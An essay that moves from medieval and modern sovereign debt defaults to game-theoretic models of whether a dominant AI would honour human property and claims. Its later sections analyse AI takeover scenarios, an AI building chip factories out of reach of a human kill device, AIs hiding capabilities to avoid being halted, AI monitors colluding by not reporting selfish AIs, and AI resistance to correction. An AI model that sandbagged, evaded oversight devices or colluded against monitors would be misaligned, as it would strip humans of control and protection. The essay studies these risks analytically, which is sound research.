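The medieval Church forbade Christians to charge interest, so for much of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries Jews did most of the open moneylending in England. They lent mainly to the king's subjects and only modest sums to the king himself, but he could tax or seize what others owed them whenever he liked. They had no place in the feudal hierarchy that protected barons from the king, and Henry III forbade them to leave the country.

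Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, explains why kings nevertheless left much of this wealth alone for more than a century. Suppose the lenders hold claims worth 100, and the king can tax their business for 15 a year. If he seizes the claims, he gets 100 once, but the lending stops and so does the tax. If 100 would earn him only 10 a year in his own projects, he does better to go on taxing. But if rival lenders arrive whom he can't tax, and the most he can get from the old ones falls to 8, he does better to seize the claims. He would also do better to seize them if the tax stayed at 15 but a war made having 100 in cash worth 20 a year to him.

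The history broadly fits this. In the later twelfth century the Jewish community paid the crown about £3,000 a year, perhaps a seventh of royal revenue, and royal officials helped lenders collect their debts. Italian lenders were active in England from the 1220s and prominent by the middle of the century. In 1239 Henry demanded a third of the Jews' movable property, and heavier demands followed. Barzel admits that the evidence is spotty. He also couldn't test his prediction that kings would bar lenders from their borrowers' trades, because he thought of it only after learning that kings had done so.

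The later taxes amounted to expropriation. According to Koyama (2010), *The political economy of expulsion*, Henry's special taxes on the Jews in the 1230s were usually about £3,000 each, payable over several years. He set one at £13,333 in 1241 and another at £40,000 in 1244. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, cites an estimate that the community's total wealth was no more than £6,000 by 1274. By then, Italian merchants were buying over £23,000 of English wool in a typical year.

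Henry's policy also hurt the crown. Lenders who needed cash for the tax sold their claims at a discount to courtiers, who seized the land that borrowers had pledged. The anger of smaller landowners helped cause the civil war of 1264–67, in which rebels destroyed the records of Jewish loans.

Koyama objects to both Veitch's and Barzel's accounts of how Jewish lending in England ended. When Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290, he owed them nothing, and he never collected most of the £20,000 in debts owed to them that he took over. He gained far more from Parliament, which granted him a tax of £116,346 on condition that Jewish lending stopped for good. Nobody trusted Edward's word, so expulsion was the only way to make that promise believable. Koyama also argues that the Italians lent mostly to a small elite and didn't directly replace Jewish lenders.

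This is a good objection to calling the expulsion a default, but the seizures that matter most for Barzel's argument began fifty years earlier. Their timing fits Henry's foreign wars at least as well as it fits the arrival of the Italians, and Parliament had refused him new taxes after 1237. Jewish lenders seem to have finally become dispensable more because the Crown had new revenue, from wool duties and parliamentary taxes, than because it had a new source of loans.

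### Templars and Italian bankers

The Templars, a crusading order, had become major lenders in France by the thirteenth century. Thery recounts that on September 14, 1307, Philip IV's chancery sent secret orders to prepare their arrest, probably to forestall an inquiry by the pope. The pope was the order's protector, but he gave way to the king and dissolved it in 1312.

Barzel notes that Italians had by then taken a major role in French finance, as his theory would suggest. But Philip had also arrested Italian merchants and seized their property in 1292, and expelled the Jews in 1306. A king who took from every rich group he could may simply have needed money. He also debased the coinage, cutting its silver content by as much as two thirds, which made him less dependent on lenders than his English rival.

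Edward I's break with his bankers is better documented. VoxEU's *The Ricciardi and Edward I* describes how the Ricciardi of Lucca collected his wool duties and advanced him money from 1275. They handled about £20,000 a year, half the king's ordinary income, and he usually owed them between £10,000 and £20,000 at roughly 15 percent interest. When war with France broke out in 1294, he asked them for cash. Credit had dried up across Europe and they couldn't raise it, so he seized their wool and the debts other people owed them, and recovered about £50,000.

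The Ricciardi probably owed Edward more than he owed them, although historians often call the episode a default. They held a large crusading tax for him, and even they hoped only that his overdraft and the seized goods would together offset most of it. Edward's offense was ruining a bank that he might have saved with a little patience.

Afterwards, other moneylenders charged Edward 40 percent or more. At that rate a loan of £50,000 costs £12,500 a year more than it would at 15 percent, so the extra interest would use up what he had recovered in four years. Bell, Brooks and Moore add that he raised up to £280,000 in war taxes, seven times his ordinary yearly income, and that these taxes helped bring on a constitutional crisis in 1297. When the Frescobaldi of Florence agreed to become his new bankers, their depositors feared that he would ruin the firm too and started a run on the bank. Edward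 promised the firm £10,000 in compensation. Some of the rise in his interest rates must have come from the war and the shortage of cash, but the run on the Frescobaldi is hard to explain except as a response to his treatment of his previous bankers.

Edward III has a worse reputation because most historians have blamed him for the collapse of two giant Florentine banks in the 1340s. Hunt doubts this in *A New Look at the Dealings of the Bardi and Peruzzi with Edward III*, arguing that the banks lacked the resources to lend Edward as much as the usual story requires, and that they could have recovered part of their money in ways that government ledgers don't record.

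Edward III owed a large group of English merchants for wool he had taken at Dordrecht, and had promised to let them off customs duties in return. By the early 1340s they had little left to lend, and honoring the promise would have used up most of the wool customs revenue for years. A few richer merchants had made him later and smaller loans and could lend again. A history on British History Online says his financial rectitude "never amounted to more than a lively sense of benefits to come," and explains his new contracts mainly by his wish to satisfy these richer merchants.

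### Philip II and the Genoese

Philip II of Spain stopped paying his bankers four times between 1556 and 1598, and they kept lending to him. Drelichman and Voth's *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* examines 438 of his short-term loans from 1566 to 1600. Genoese families supplied about two thirds of the money.

No court could force Philip II of Spain, the most powerful monarch in Europe, to repay his debts, but his lenders recovered most of their money in two large defaults. In 1575 he stopped payment on 12.3 million ducats, nearly twice his annual revenue. Two years later he agreed to repay an average of 62 percent in long-term bonds, and the bankers lent him another 4.2 million. In 1596 he stopped payment on 5.4 million, and his lenders lost about 20 percent.

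The historian James Conklin argued that a sanction made Philip II settle with his Genoese lenders. After the 1575 default, the Genoese refused to transfer money to Flanders for Philip's army, and the army mutinied the next year and sacked Antwerp. But Drelichman and Voth show that German and Spanish bankers moved money there instead, and the crown carried some itself. Flanders received about 1.25 million ducats a year during the default, compared with 1.1 million in the four years before it. Philip had set aside more than twice what the mutineers were owed.

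On their account, the refusal to lend was what hurt him. He was almost always at war, and American silver brought in 40 percent of his revenue in some years and almost nothing in others. He couldn't do as Bulow and Rogoff suggest and save abroad instead, because foreign bankers could cheat him too. One Genoese banker had failed to return a 300,000-ducat deposit.

The Genoese had also made it hard for any one of them to settle with the king alone. They lent in overlapping groups, pledged one another's bonds as collateral, and collected debts on each other's behalf. In 1569, for example, two bankers lent the king 80,000 ducats, and half of the repayment was to come through six other Genoese. If the two had later made a private deal with the king, the others could have kept that half. Philip's officials tried to split the group in both crises by offering better treatment of old debts in return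 for new loans. Some bankers negotiated, but none reached a separate deal.

Even the Fuggers of Augsburg wouldn't lend, though Philip had exempted them from the default and was still paying them. Their agent in Spain wanted to lend, but in September 1576 Hans Fugger wrote to his brother that the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then treat the family like the Genoese. In Kletzer and Wright's theory, this fear keeps new lenders away.

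One letter is weak evidence of what dozens of bankers thought, as Drelichman and Voth partly concede. The defaults also look excusable, since royal revenue had been below trend for several years each time. The 1577 settlement came after sales taxes had almost tripled, so Philip may have settled then because he could afford to, though this explains his timing better than his decision to pay at all.

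### Britain after 1688

In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million he owed London's goldsmith bankers, who could do little about it. After the revolution of 1688, the crown could no longer raise taxes or default on its debts without Parliament, where many of its lenders sat. Government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. In the standard account of this period, North and Weingast argue that lenders now trusted the government because their own representatives controlled it, and that the money helped Britain defeat France.

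Koyama notes that economic historians have widely contested the claim that the revolution made borrowing cheaper. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, for instance, found that the government's interest rates stayed high for decades. The growth of the debt is harder to dismiss, though war also gave the government much more reason to borrow. David Stasavage argues that even an autocrat can make believable promises if breaking them would hurt enough of his own supporters.

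In Britain, creditors took control of the debtor, which protected only the people who shared that control. In Koyama's history, the growth of Parliament made landowners' property safer but left England's Jews worse off, because it gave the king a reason to trade away their rights.

### Great powers that stopped paying, 1918–1934

In February 1918 the Soviet government repudiated the tsars' foreign debts, which came to billions of gold rubles and included the savings of many small French investors. The creditors' governments sent troops into the Russian civil war, for reasons that went well beyond the debts, and withheld diplomatic recognition. Gill reports the legal scholar Odette Lienau's finding that the creditors were divided and responded in different ways. Britain signed a trade agreement in 1921, and when the powers met at Genoa in 1922 to press for payment, Germany settled its claims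 separately at nearby Rapallo. In the 1990s Russia paid France $400 million, a small fraction of what bondholders had lost.

Between 1918 and 1921 the Soviet government also nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned grain from peasants, and the economy collapsed. Guive blames the collapse on the attack on property, but the country was fighting a civil war at the same time.

The Allied governments of the First World War owed the United States about $10 billion, of which Britain owed more than $4 billion. The United States was richer than any of them, but it would not send warships to collect. France defaulted in December 1932. Britain made token payments in 1933 and stopped in 1934. According to Gill, British officials had come to doubt that a settlement would bring any economic or political reward, and were encouraged by how little France had suffered for defaulting.

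Congress responded in 1934 by forbidding Americans to lend to governments in default on these debts. The ban probably made little difference to Britain in 1939, when it had to pay cash for American arms, because neutrality laws would have blocked most loans anyway. By 1941 the United States was supplying Britain without immediate payment because it did not want Britain to lose the war. Finland had paid in full and was much admired in America for it, but received little American help against the Soviet Union.

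The American government was meanwhile breaking a promise of its own. Many American bonds, public and private, had a clause requiring payment in gold dollars of a fixed weight, so that the borrower couldn't repay in devalued dollars. Congress voided these clauses in June 1933, and in January 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. A creditor owed $100 under such a clause should then have received about $169 but got only $100. In 1935 the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its word on its own bonds, but that the bondholder who sued had suffered no loss he could claim damages for.

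That argument had some merit, because prices had fallen by about a quarter since 1929 and $100 bought more than it had when many of these creditors lent it. The default hit foreigners and Americans alike, and the government went on borrowing cheaply. Lenders may have excused a measure taken in a depression, or had nowhere safer to put their money.

### Promises to Native nations

Between 1778 and 1871 the United States ratified more than 360 treaties with Native nations. In many of them, the nations gave up land in exchange for yearly payments and a guarantee that they could keep the rest. The government kept some of these promises. In 1794 it promised the Six Nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, goods worth $4,500 a year, and it still sends them cloth, though it has never raised the sum to keep up with prices.

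The United States broke many of its larger promises to Native nations. Several treaties had guaranteed the Cherokees their remaining land in the Southeast. In 1835 a small faction signed it away for $5 million and territory farther west, and in 1838 the army forced out most of the nation, some 16,000 people. Thousands died. The Sioux fought a war in which they forced the army to abandon its forts, and an 1868 treaty then reserved the Black Hills for them. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. A century later the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

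Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from this history. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that honor often fails between parties of very unequal power, since Europeans broke deals once the tribes could no longer resist, though a footnote concedes that Europeans mostly kept some other deals. Guive thinks the removal of the Cherokees was a mistake because it made other nations less willing to trust American offers, which made the later wars worse. He attributes the mistake to racism and to the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land.

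The Black Hills fit the first reading closely. The treaty lasted as long as the Sioux were dangerous and their land looked worthless. Guive may be right that broken promises prolonged the wars, but the United States could sustain longer wars, and it won them. Other Native nations took the warning, but they were in no position to punish the breach severely. White settlers had little reason to fear for their own titles, and many had gained land.

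### Who got paid

| Case | Were the creditors still useful? | Did they act together? | Did others take it as a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish lenders in England, 1239–90 | Less and less, as taxes drained them | They had no means to | Little sign of it; Italians kept lending |
| Templars, 1307 | Perhaps, but Philip had other sources of money | Yes, as a single order | Unclear |
| Ricciardi, 1294 | No, once they ran out of cash | No | Yes, there was a run on their successors |
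| Genoese, 1575 and 1596 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the Fuggers refused to lend |
| British lenders after 1688 | Yes | Yes, through Parliament | No comparable default |
| Holders of tsarist bonds, 1918 | Somewhat, for trade and new credit | No | Some did |
| The United States as war creditor, 1932–34 | Yes, though Britain doubted it | Only one creditor | France's default encouraged Britain's |
| Holders of gold-clause bonds, 1933–34 | Yes | No | No |
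| Native nations | Seldom, once they had ceded their land | Sometimes | Mainly other Native nations |

Being useful to the debtor seems to have helped creditors more than being united. The Templars were about as united as lenders can be, and it didn't help them. But usefulness wasn't always enough. The American government broke its promise to holders of gold-clause bonds even though it wanted to keep borrowing from them, presumably because it expected them to keep lending individually. The Genoese did well because Philip II needed them and they could refuse as a group to lend to him.

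A warning mattered only when it reached people the debtor still needed to persuade. The Frescobaldi's depositors, for example, cost Edward I £10,000, at least on paper.

These cases can't show how often powerful debtors cheat, because writers picked them for their drama. If a hundred rulers had no longer needed a lender and ninety had quietly repaid him, historians would still write mostly about the other ten. It is also too easy to decide afterwards that a creditor had stopped being useful when the main evidence is that the king robbed him. And in most of the cases, several things changed at once. Henry III acquired Italian lenders, expensive wars and an uncooperative Parliament within about twenty years, and we can't separate their effects using one country's history.

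### What a creditor with nothing left to lend might keep

Humans could copy the Genoese only while a dominant AI order needed something from them at short notice that it couldn't store or get elsewhere. If it needed only some of them, it could pay only those who could still supply something, as Edward III did. Lenders in Britain did better by gaining a say in the debtor's decisions, but humans would have to gain theirs before the AI order became dominant, and then keep it from taking that say away.

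The cloth that the United States sends the Haudenosaunee each year is a more modest precedent. A very rich debtor may keep a small promise for centuries because breaking it would save almost nothing. A rich enough AI order might honor many pensions and bonds for the same reason. It might be less willing to honor claims to land, because humans own a good deal of ground that it might want for mines, power stations and data centers. The United States gave up little by honoring the Black Hills treaty until somebody found gold there.

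## Formal models of humans facing a stronger AI

Powerful debtors tended to keep paying people who were still useful to them. Three recent models based on similar reasoning give very different results for AI. Thompson finds that even a superintelligence with no concern for humans would usually leave them enough to keep working. Mohseni finds that a sufficiently capable AI would leave humans worse off than they were before AI, unless it cared about them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs could live by trading with each other for a long time if AIs had legal rights.

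### Weakening humans step by step

Thompson's AI wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper.

At first, human governments can punish theft, for instance by cutting off the AI's electricity. They will do this only if punishing the AI would harm them less than losing the zinc. The AI buys the zinc if it expects to be punished for theft, and otherwise steals it without being punished.

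Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish, but lets people move part of their production to a rival AI that takes less from them. Let *S* be what the AI gets in a year when it takes everything, *T* what it gets in a year when it takes a moderate amount, and *s* what it can still get each year after people have left. Let *δ* be the value to the AI today of receiving 1 next year. The AI takes the moderate amount if

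*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5. Then *δ* must be at least 80/95, or about 0.84, so the AI will restrain itself if it discounts the future at less than about 19 percent a year.

Next, Thompson removes the rivals. The inequality stays the same, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. A ruler who expects to tax a country for a long time gains from its prosperity, which the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. An AI with this interest might even limit its own powers if that made people produce more. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery: a patient owner would feed, educate and heal human workers because doing so was profitable.

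Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals, since a shortsighted AI might loot where a patient one would tax. But a long-lived AI could still discount the future heavily. If it could earn 31 percent a year on what it seized, as in the earlier example of a very fast-growing economy, its *δ* would be only about 0.76, and with the numbers above it would take everything. Barzel's medieval kings faced the same choice when a war made ready cash unusually valuable.

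### When the AI has to pay first

In Thompson's last stage, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs compete for the same people and none can count on next year's tax. People respond by producing only what they need to live on. There is then little to steal, and an AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. It does so if

*β* ≥ *I*/*E*

where *E* is the value of the zinc on delivery, *I* is what the AI would gain by ignoring humans, and *β* is the value today of receiving 1 on delivery. If the zinc is worth 10 and ignoring humans is worth 9, *β* must be at least 0.9. Nobody has to organize this boycott, because anyone who produced a surplus would only lose it.

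The humans are the debtors in this model, so it explains why they might repay an AI, but not why an AI would repay them. Thompson concludes that humans would always deliver, since the AI would otherwise seize what little they had. But his payoffs leave out the work people would avoid by keeping the advance and producing nothing. If they valued avoiding that work more than what the AI could seize, they would default, and an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay the advance. A superintelligence could presumably think of a harsher punishment, but it might then use the same threat to make people work without pay.

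Every stage after the first also depends on the AI getting more from human producers than it could get without them. Suppose the AI in the earlier example could run the mines with robots and get 25 a year, so that *s* is 25 instead of 5. Then *δ* would have to be at least 80/75, which is more than 1, and no amount of patience would stop the AI from seizing the mines. Thompson rules this out by assuming that *T* is greater than *s*.

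He briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, but that its projects might still harm people, for instance through pollution, and that people might then pay it to stop. It isn't clear what they could pay with if the AI needed nothing they had.

### The price of human cooperation

Mohseni doesn't assume that the AI needs humans, and instead treats this as a quantity that can vary. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources between them. The outcome depends on five numbers:

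- *θ* is the AI's independence, meaning the share of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. It runs from 0, when the AI can do nothing alone, to 1, when humans add nothing.
- *γ* is the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, as a share of what the AI could produce with all the resources.
- *x_h* is the share of the resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.
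- *κ* is the AI's capability, or how much it achieves toward its own goals with each unit of resources.
- *α* is its alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare rather than its own goals. It runs from 0 to 1.

Take an AI with no care for humans, so that *α* is 0. If it refuses a deal and keeps everything, it produces *κθ* and loses *κγ* to human resistance. If it leaves humans a share *x* and they cooperate, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It therefore prefers a deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Humans need at least *x_h* to be no worse off than before, so a deal that achieves this requires

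*x_h* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

The AI's capability cancels out, so greater capability hurts humans here only if it makes the AI less dependent on them or makes the damage humans can do relatively smaller. In Bulow and Rogoff's debt limit, creditors can never collect more than the gains from trade. Here, humans' leverage from the AI's dependence on them adds to their leverage from the damage they can do, because they might also destroy things that the AI made without them.

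Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that *x_h* is 0.1. If humans can do no damage, a deal that leaves them no worse off than before is possible only while *θ* is below 0.9. At a *θ* of 0.95, human help is worth at most 5 percent of the resources to the AI, but humans need 10 percent to be as well off as before.

Once *θ* reaches 1, humans would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce, which gets harder as the AI grows. If humans could do damage equal to today's world output, and the AI could produce a thousand times that, *γ* would be only 0.001.

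Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to keep the threat large, such as an imperfect off switch or a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack. If the device had a 30 percent chance of destroying half of the AI's output, the expected damage would be 15 percent of output, which is enough in this example. But an AI that dealt with humans only because of the device would be better off without humans, so it would have a strong reason to build chip factories the device couldn't reach.

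### Needed but badly paid

Even when a good deal for humans is possible, they may not get it. In bargaining theory, a party can count only on what it would have if talks failed, and for humans that could be much less than they had before AI. Suppose a conflict would leave them with half their former welfare, and that 5 percent of the resources is enough to keep them working. By Mohseni's formula for human welfare, an AI with all the bargaining power would give them that 5 percent and leave them about 38 percent worse off than before AI, even though it needed their work.

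Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. The condition for a good deal held in 62 percent of them, but humans got such a deal from an uncaring AI in only 37 percent. In the rest, the AI's bargaining power was too great. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

Competition also affects the human share. If several AIs want the same human help, their bidding can raise that share to at most 1 − *θ*. Groups of humans who can supply the same help underbid one another until each group gets only what it would have without a deal.

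Control of something scarce can therefore protect a few people without protecting everyone else. In one example, 5 percent of the population controls the chips that an AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, until *θ* reaches about 0.92. For everyone else to stay better off when *θ* is only 0.5, the AI's care for them, *α*, must be 0.81. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. If the majority matched the elite in both respects, it would also need no care when *θ* is 0.5.

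### How much an AI would have to care

When humans have nothing to offer and can do no damage, only care is left. Leaving them *x_h* costs the AI *κx_h* of its own output, which it weights by 1 − *α*. It also gives humans back their former welfare, *b*, which it weights by *α*. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

*α* > *κx_h*/(*κx_h* + *b*)

In Mohseni's units, *b* is 0.632. If *x_h* is 0.1, *α* must be at least 0.61 when *κ* is 10, at least 10/10.632 (about 0.94) when *κ* is 100, and more than 0.99 when *κ* is 1,000.

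This is only a minimum, because an AI that prefers giving humans 10 percent to giving them nothing might prefer a smaller share even more. In the middle example, an AI with an *α* of 0.95 that could set the share freely would choose about 6.4 percent, leaving humans with three quarters of their former welfare. For an AI with that much bargaining power, the required *α* is about 0.965.

As Mohseni points out, the value of *α* depends on the units chosen for human welfare and for the AI's goals. An *α* of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that an AI behaves well 94 percent of the time. In any fixed units, *α* still tends toward 1, but only under a further assumption about the AI's goals.

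### Goals that an AI could satisfy

The required *α* approaches 1 only if more resources always help the AI, and help it more as it becomes more capable. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. If an AI instead wanted only ten million paperclips and had already made them, leaving humans a tenth of the resources would not hinder its goal, so even slight care for them would be enough for it to do so.

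In Mohseni's computations for AIs that are highly independent, bargain strongly and could badly hurt humans in a conflict, the median required *α* is 0.984 if the value of the AIs' goals grows with capability and 0.511 if it doesn't. Capability also matters less if it reduces the resources needed to support humans. If AI raised the productivity of resources in human hands as fast as its own capability grew, the required *α* could level off at around 0.73. Mohseni doubts that productivity would keep pace indefinitely, since people need some land, food and energy however good technology becomes.

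*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive humans. Mohseni credits Barnett with the argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided that the AI's goals are limited and people want only to consume. If people also want to be able to correct the AI, even an AI with limited goals must care about them somewhat to accept this, because a correction might change its goals. The more effective the oversight, the more the AI must care about people to accept it.

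An AI that could get everything it wanted without touching human resources might leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then be no worse off than before AI. This would help some claimants much more than others, since the AI wouldn't evict a farmer but also wouldn't pay a pension.

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought, the research group that published the proposal, says that if the AI turned out to have bad goals, humans might be able to pay it not to rebel, perhaps with as little as 10 cents a day.

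Here, too, the humans make the payments. Forethought also acknowledges that the argument doesn't hold for AIs that are almost certain to win a rebellion. Suppose a small payment gives an AI 90 percent of the satisfaction it would get from winning, and losing gives it none. It will cooperate unless its chance of winning is above 90 percent, which a dominant AI order's would be. But such an AI would gain only the remaining 10 percent of satisfaction by taking everything, so a little concern for humans might still be enough to restrain it.

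The strongest objection to Mohseni's more pessimistic results is probably that an AI's goals might be satiable. But that wouldn't make exchange a source of protection for humans. An AI that gives humans something because it has plenty is acting from care or indifference, and humans have no way to make it continue.

### Promises from an AI that is getting stronger

Humans have the most leverage before an AI becomes independent, so they have reason to bargain early. In Mohseni's two-period model of this problem, humans can halt further development after the first period and keep the terms they have. They will do so if they expect worse terms later, even when the gains from continuing could be divided so that both sides were better off.

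A binding promise of a future share would prevent such waste. But the promise would bind only if the AI could not escape it after becoming stronger, and perhaps cleverer than whoever enforced it. The governments in Bulow and Rogoff's model had a similar problem, since they could always ask for new terms.

A moderately caring AI can make the problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, humans halt wastefully in 65 percent of the later situations considered when *α* is 0, and in 86 percent when it is 0.8. The caring AI gives humans a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. The waste disappears only when *α* reaches about 0.995.

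Humans would also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI has a reason to hide its abilities, as long as hiding them is easy enough. This includes an aligned AI that values continuing to run. Humans who based their decision on capability tests might therefore lose the information they needed to use their leverage.

### Keeping generous AIs in the majority

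An AI order might consist of many systems, some more generous to humans than others. In Mohseni's model of this, each kind of AI grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A generous AI leaves humans a share *x_a* and a selfish one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a selfish AI with probability *q* and take a fraction *σ* of its resources. Selfish AIs spread if

*σq* < *x_a*

If generous AIs give up 10 percent of their resources and monitors take half the resources of each selfish AI they catch, the monitors must catch at least a fifth of the selfish AIs.

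Monitoring becomes less reliable if the monitors are AIs, because selfish ones won't report each other. Suppose monitors would catch 80 percent of selfish AIs if all the other AIs were generous, and the rate falls in proportion to the share of AIs that are selfish. Selfish AIs then die out if they start as less than 75 percent of the population, and take over if they start above that. If monitors would catch only 25 percent when all the other AIs were generous, the tipping point falls to 20 percent.

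Generosity is easier to protect when it takes few resources. If humans could live well on a thousandth of the resources, monitors who confiscated half of a caught AI's resources would need to catch only one selfish AI in 500 to deter selfishness. But the generous AIs would still have to divide the burden of supporting humans, and each would prefer that another carried it. Mohseni shows that a single AI that has resources but cares too little about humans can eventually reduce the human share to *x_h* or below.

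Competition among AIs thus helps humans in Thompson's model but can hurt them in Mohseni's. In Thompson's model, AIs compete for what humans produce, so an AI that takes too much loses the humans who produce for it. In Mohseni's model of selection, an AI gains nothing by being generous, so selfish AIs grow faster unless somebody punishes them. Mohseni counts developers retiring bad models, and customers leaving them, as punishment. An AI order that humans couldn't coerce would have to do most of the punishing itself.

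### Trade under legal rights

Salib and Goldstein begin with today's law, under which AIs are property and their owners may shut them down. They model humans and AIs as two players in a prisoner's dilemma. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

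A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, so that the two sides can make many small deals that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

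This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would usually just require more exchanges, but with enough discounting no number would suffice. If the AI values each exchange 1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the two sides would need more than eighty exchanges a year. More generally, at that rate, trade would have to bring the AI about 5 percent of the value of a successful attack every year, forever. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation also requires that no exchange be known in advance to be the last, much as Eaton and Gersovitz's lenders required that no loan be known to be the last.

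Even then, peace depends on what each side expects. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so both may attack out of fear. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to be peaceful. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think humans should grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to trade.

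Salib and Goldstein divide AIs by power. Humans can reliably control low-power AIs, so rights make little difference to safety. Their proposal to give AIs legal rights is meant for moderate-power AIs, which might win a conflict with humans but would risk losing a lot. They set aside high-power AIs, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it, because legal rights wouldn't restrain them.

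In their example of an even fight, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have a 50 percent chance of winning the rest, so each could expect 40 percent from fighting. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each side more than that. But if the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI could expect about 98 percent from fighting, so humans could get no more than about 2 percent by bargaining. That might still be a fortune in a very large economy, but it would fall to zero if the AI became certain of winning without destroying anything.

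A dominant AI order is close to the high-power case, since humans couldn't coerce it. But Salib and Goldstein don't put every superintelligence in that category, because they think humans might remain useful to one.

### Would humans still have something to sell?

Their main reason is comparative advantage. A lawyer who prepares tax returns faster than her accountant may still hire him, because she earns more by spending that time practicing law. Similarly, an AI better than humans at everything might still hire them if its own effort was worth more elsewhere. Thompson relies on the same argument when he assumes that an AI will want human zinc.

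An AI that can copy itself is more likely to be short of chips or energy than time. Suppose a repair would take either chip time worth 100 to the AI or a day's work from a human whose upkeep uses energy worth 10. If chips are scarce, the AI hires the human. But if energy is the only scarce resource, and the AI's robot uses 1 unit of it where the human needs 10, the AI does the repair itself and would rather have the energy that keeps the human alive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this case, but suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and so be limited by chips again.

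Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who makes the optimistic case from comparative advantage, still thinks an AI might gain from starving humans if it could turn energy into more computing. Factories can turn energy and materials into chips, so a shortage of chips may not last. Nobody knows which resource would stay scarce longest in an AI economy, and the answer matters more to human prospects than most of the game theory does.

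Comparative advantage also guarantees only that humans add something. If *θ* were 0.97, their help would be worth at most 3 percent of the resources to the AI, but in the earlier example they need 10 percent to live as well as before. If 3 percent were enough to keep them working, they might get it, but they would have only about two fifths of their former welfare. Thompson and Mohseni therefore disagree partly about what result to hope for, since Thompson would count this as escaping catastrophe and Mohseni would count it as a failure.

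| Model | What the AI wants from humans | What counts as a good result | What is left if humans supply nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Output such as zinc | The AI doesn't take everything | Indifference, or a payment to the AI |
| Mohseni | Anything from a great deal to nothing | Humans are as well off as before AI | The AI's care, or the threat of damage |
| Salib and Goldstein | Labor and resources | Neither side attacks | The cost of fighting |

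None of the three papers finds that trade would protect people if the AI wanted nothing from humans, so they are closer on this question than their conclusions suggest.

Even continued trade might not protect existing human claims, because the people who hold them may not be the people with something to sell. Thompson's taxing AI has to leave miners enough to keep them digging. But it could cancel the dividends of the mine's retired shareholders without losing any zinc, unless it needed new human investors. Mohseni's caring AI values human welfare, so it might help a poor person with no shares before a rich one with many.

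Owners of land or energy would have something to sell even if human labor were worthless, and Salib and Goldstein think AIs might trade for these resources as well as for labor. But they point out that this trade would last only until the owners had sold their resources. Owners could make it last longer by renting out their land instead of selling it, provided the AIs kept recognizing their ownership.

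## Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

Even AIs that needed nothing from humans might have a reason to honor human claims if they owned property themselves and feared that seizing human property would make their own less safe.

### Retiring among robots

At a 2009 workshop the economist Robin Hanson attended, most of the experts thought it very important that future robots have the right values. He replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that good law matters more. He argued that people who had to move abroad would look for a country where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and they had little fear of robbery or violence. They wouldn't choose it by how its residents answer surveys about their values. People retiring abroad would worry less about the demand for their skills, but just as much about robbery.

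Humans among far more capable robots would be like those retirees. Hanson thinks their "retirement income" could keep them comfortable in such a rich economy, but only if the robots use the same law with humans as among themselves. If humans had a separate law, robots could repeal it without losing any protection of their own.

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, applies this to emulations, computer models of particular human brains. He expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human. After a career of a century or two, it would retire to a slower life of leisure. Humans would live on their investments in the emulations' economy, and the retired emulations would be their allies, because a war or revolution would threaten both groups.

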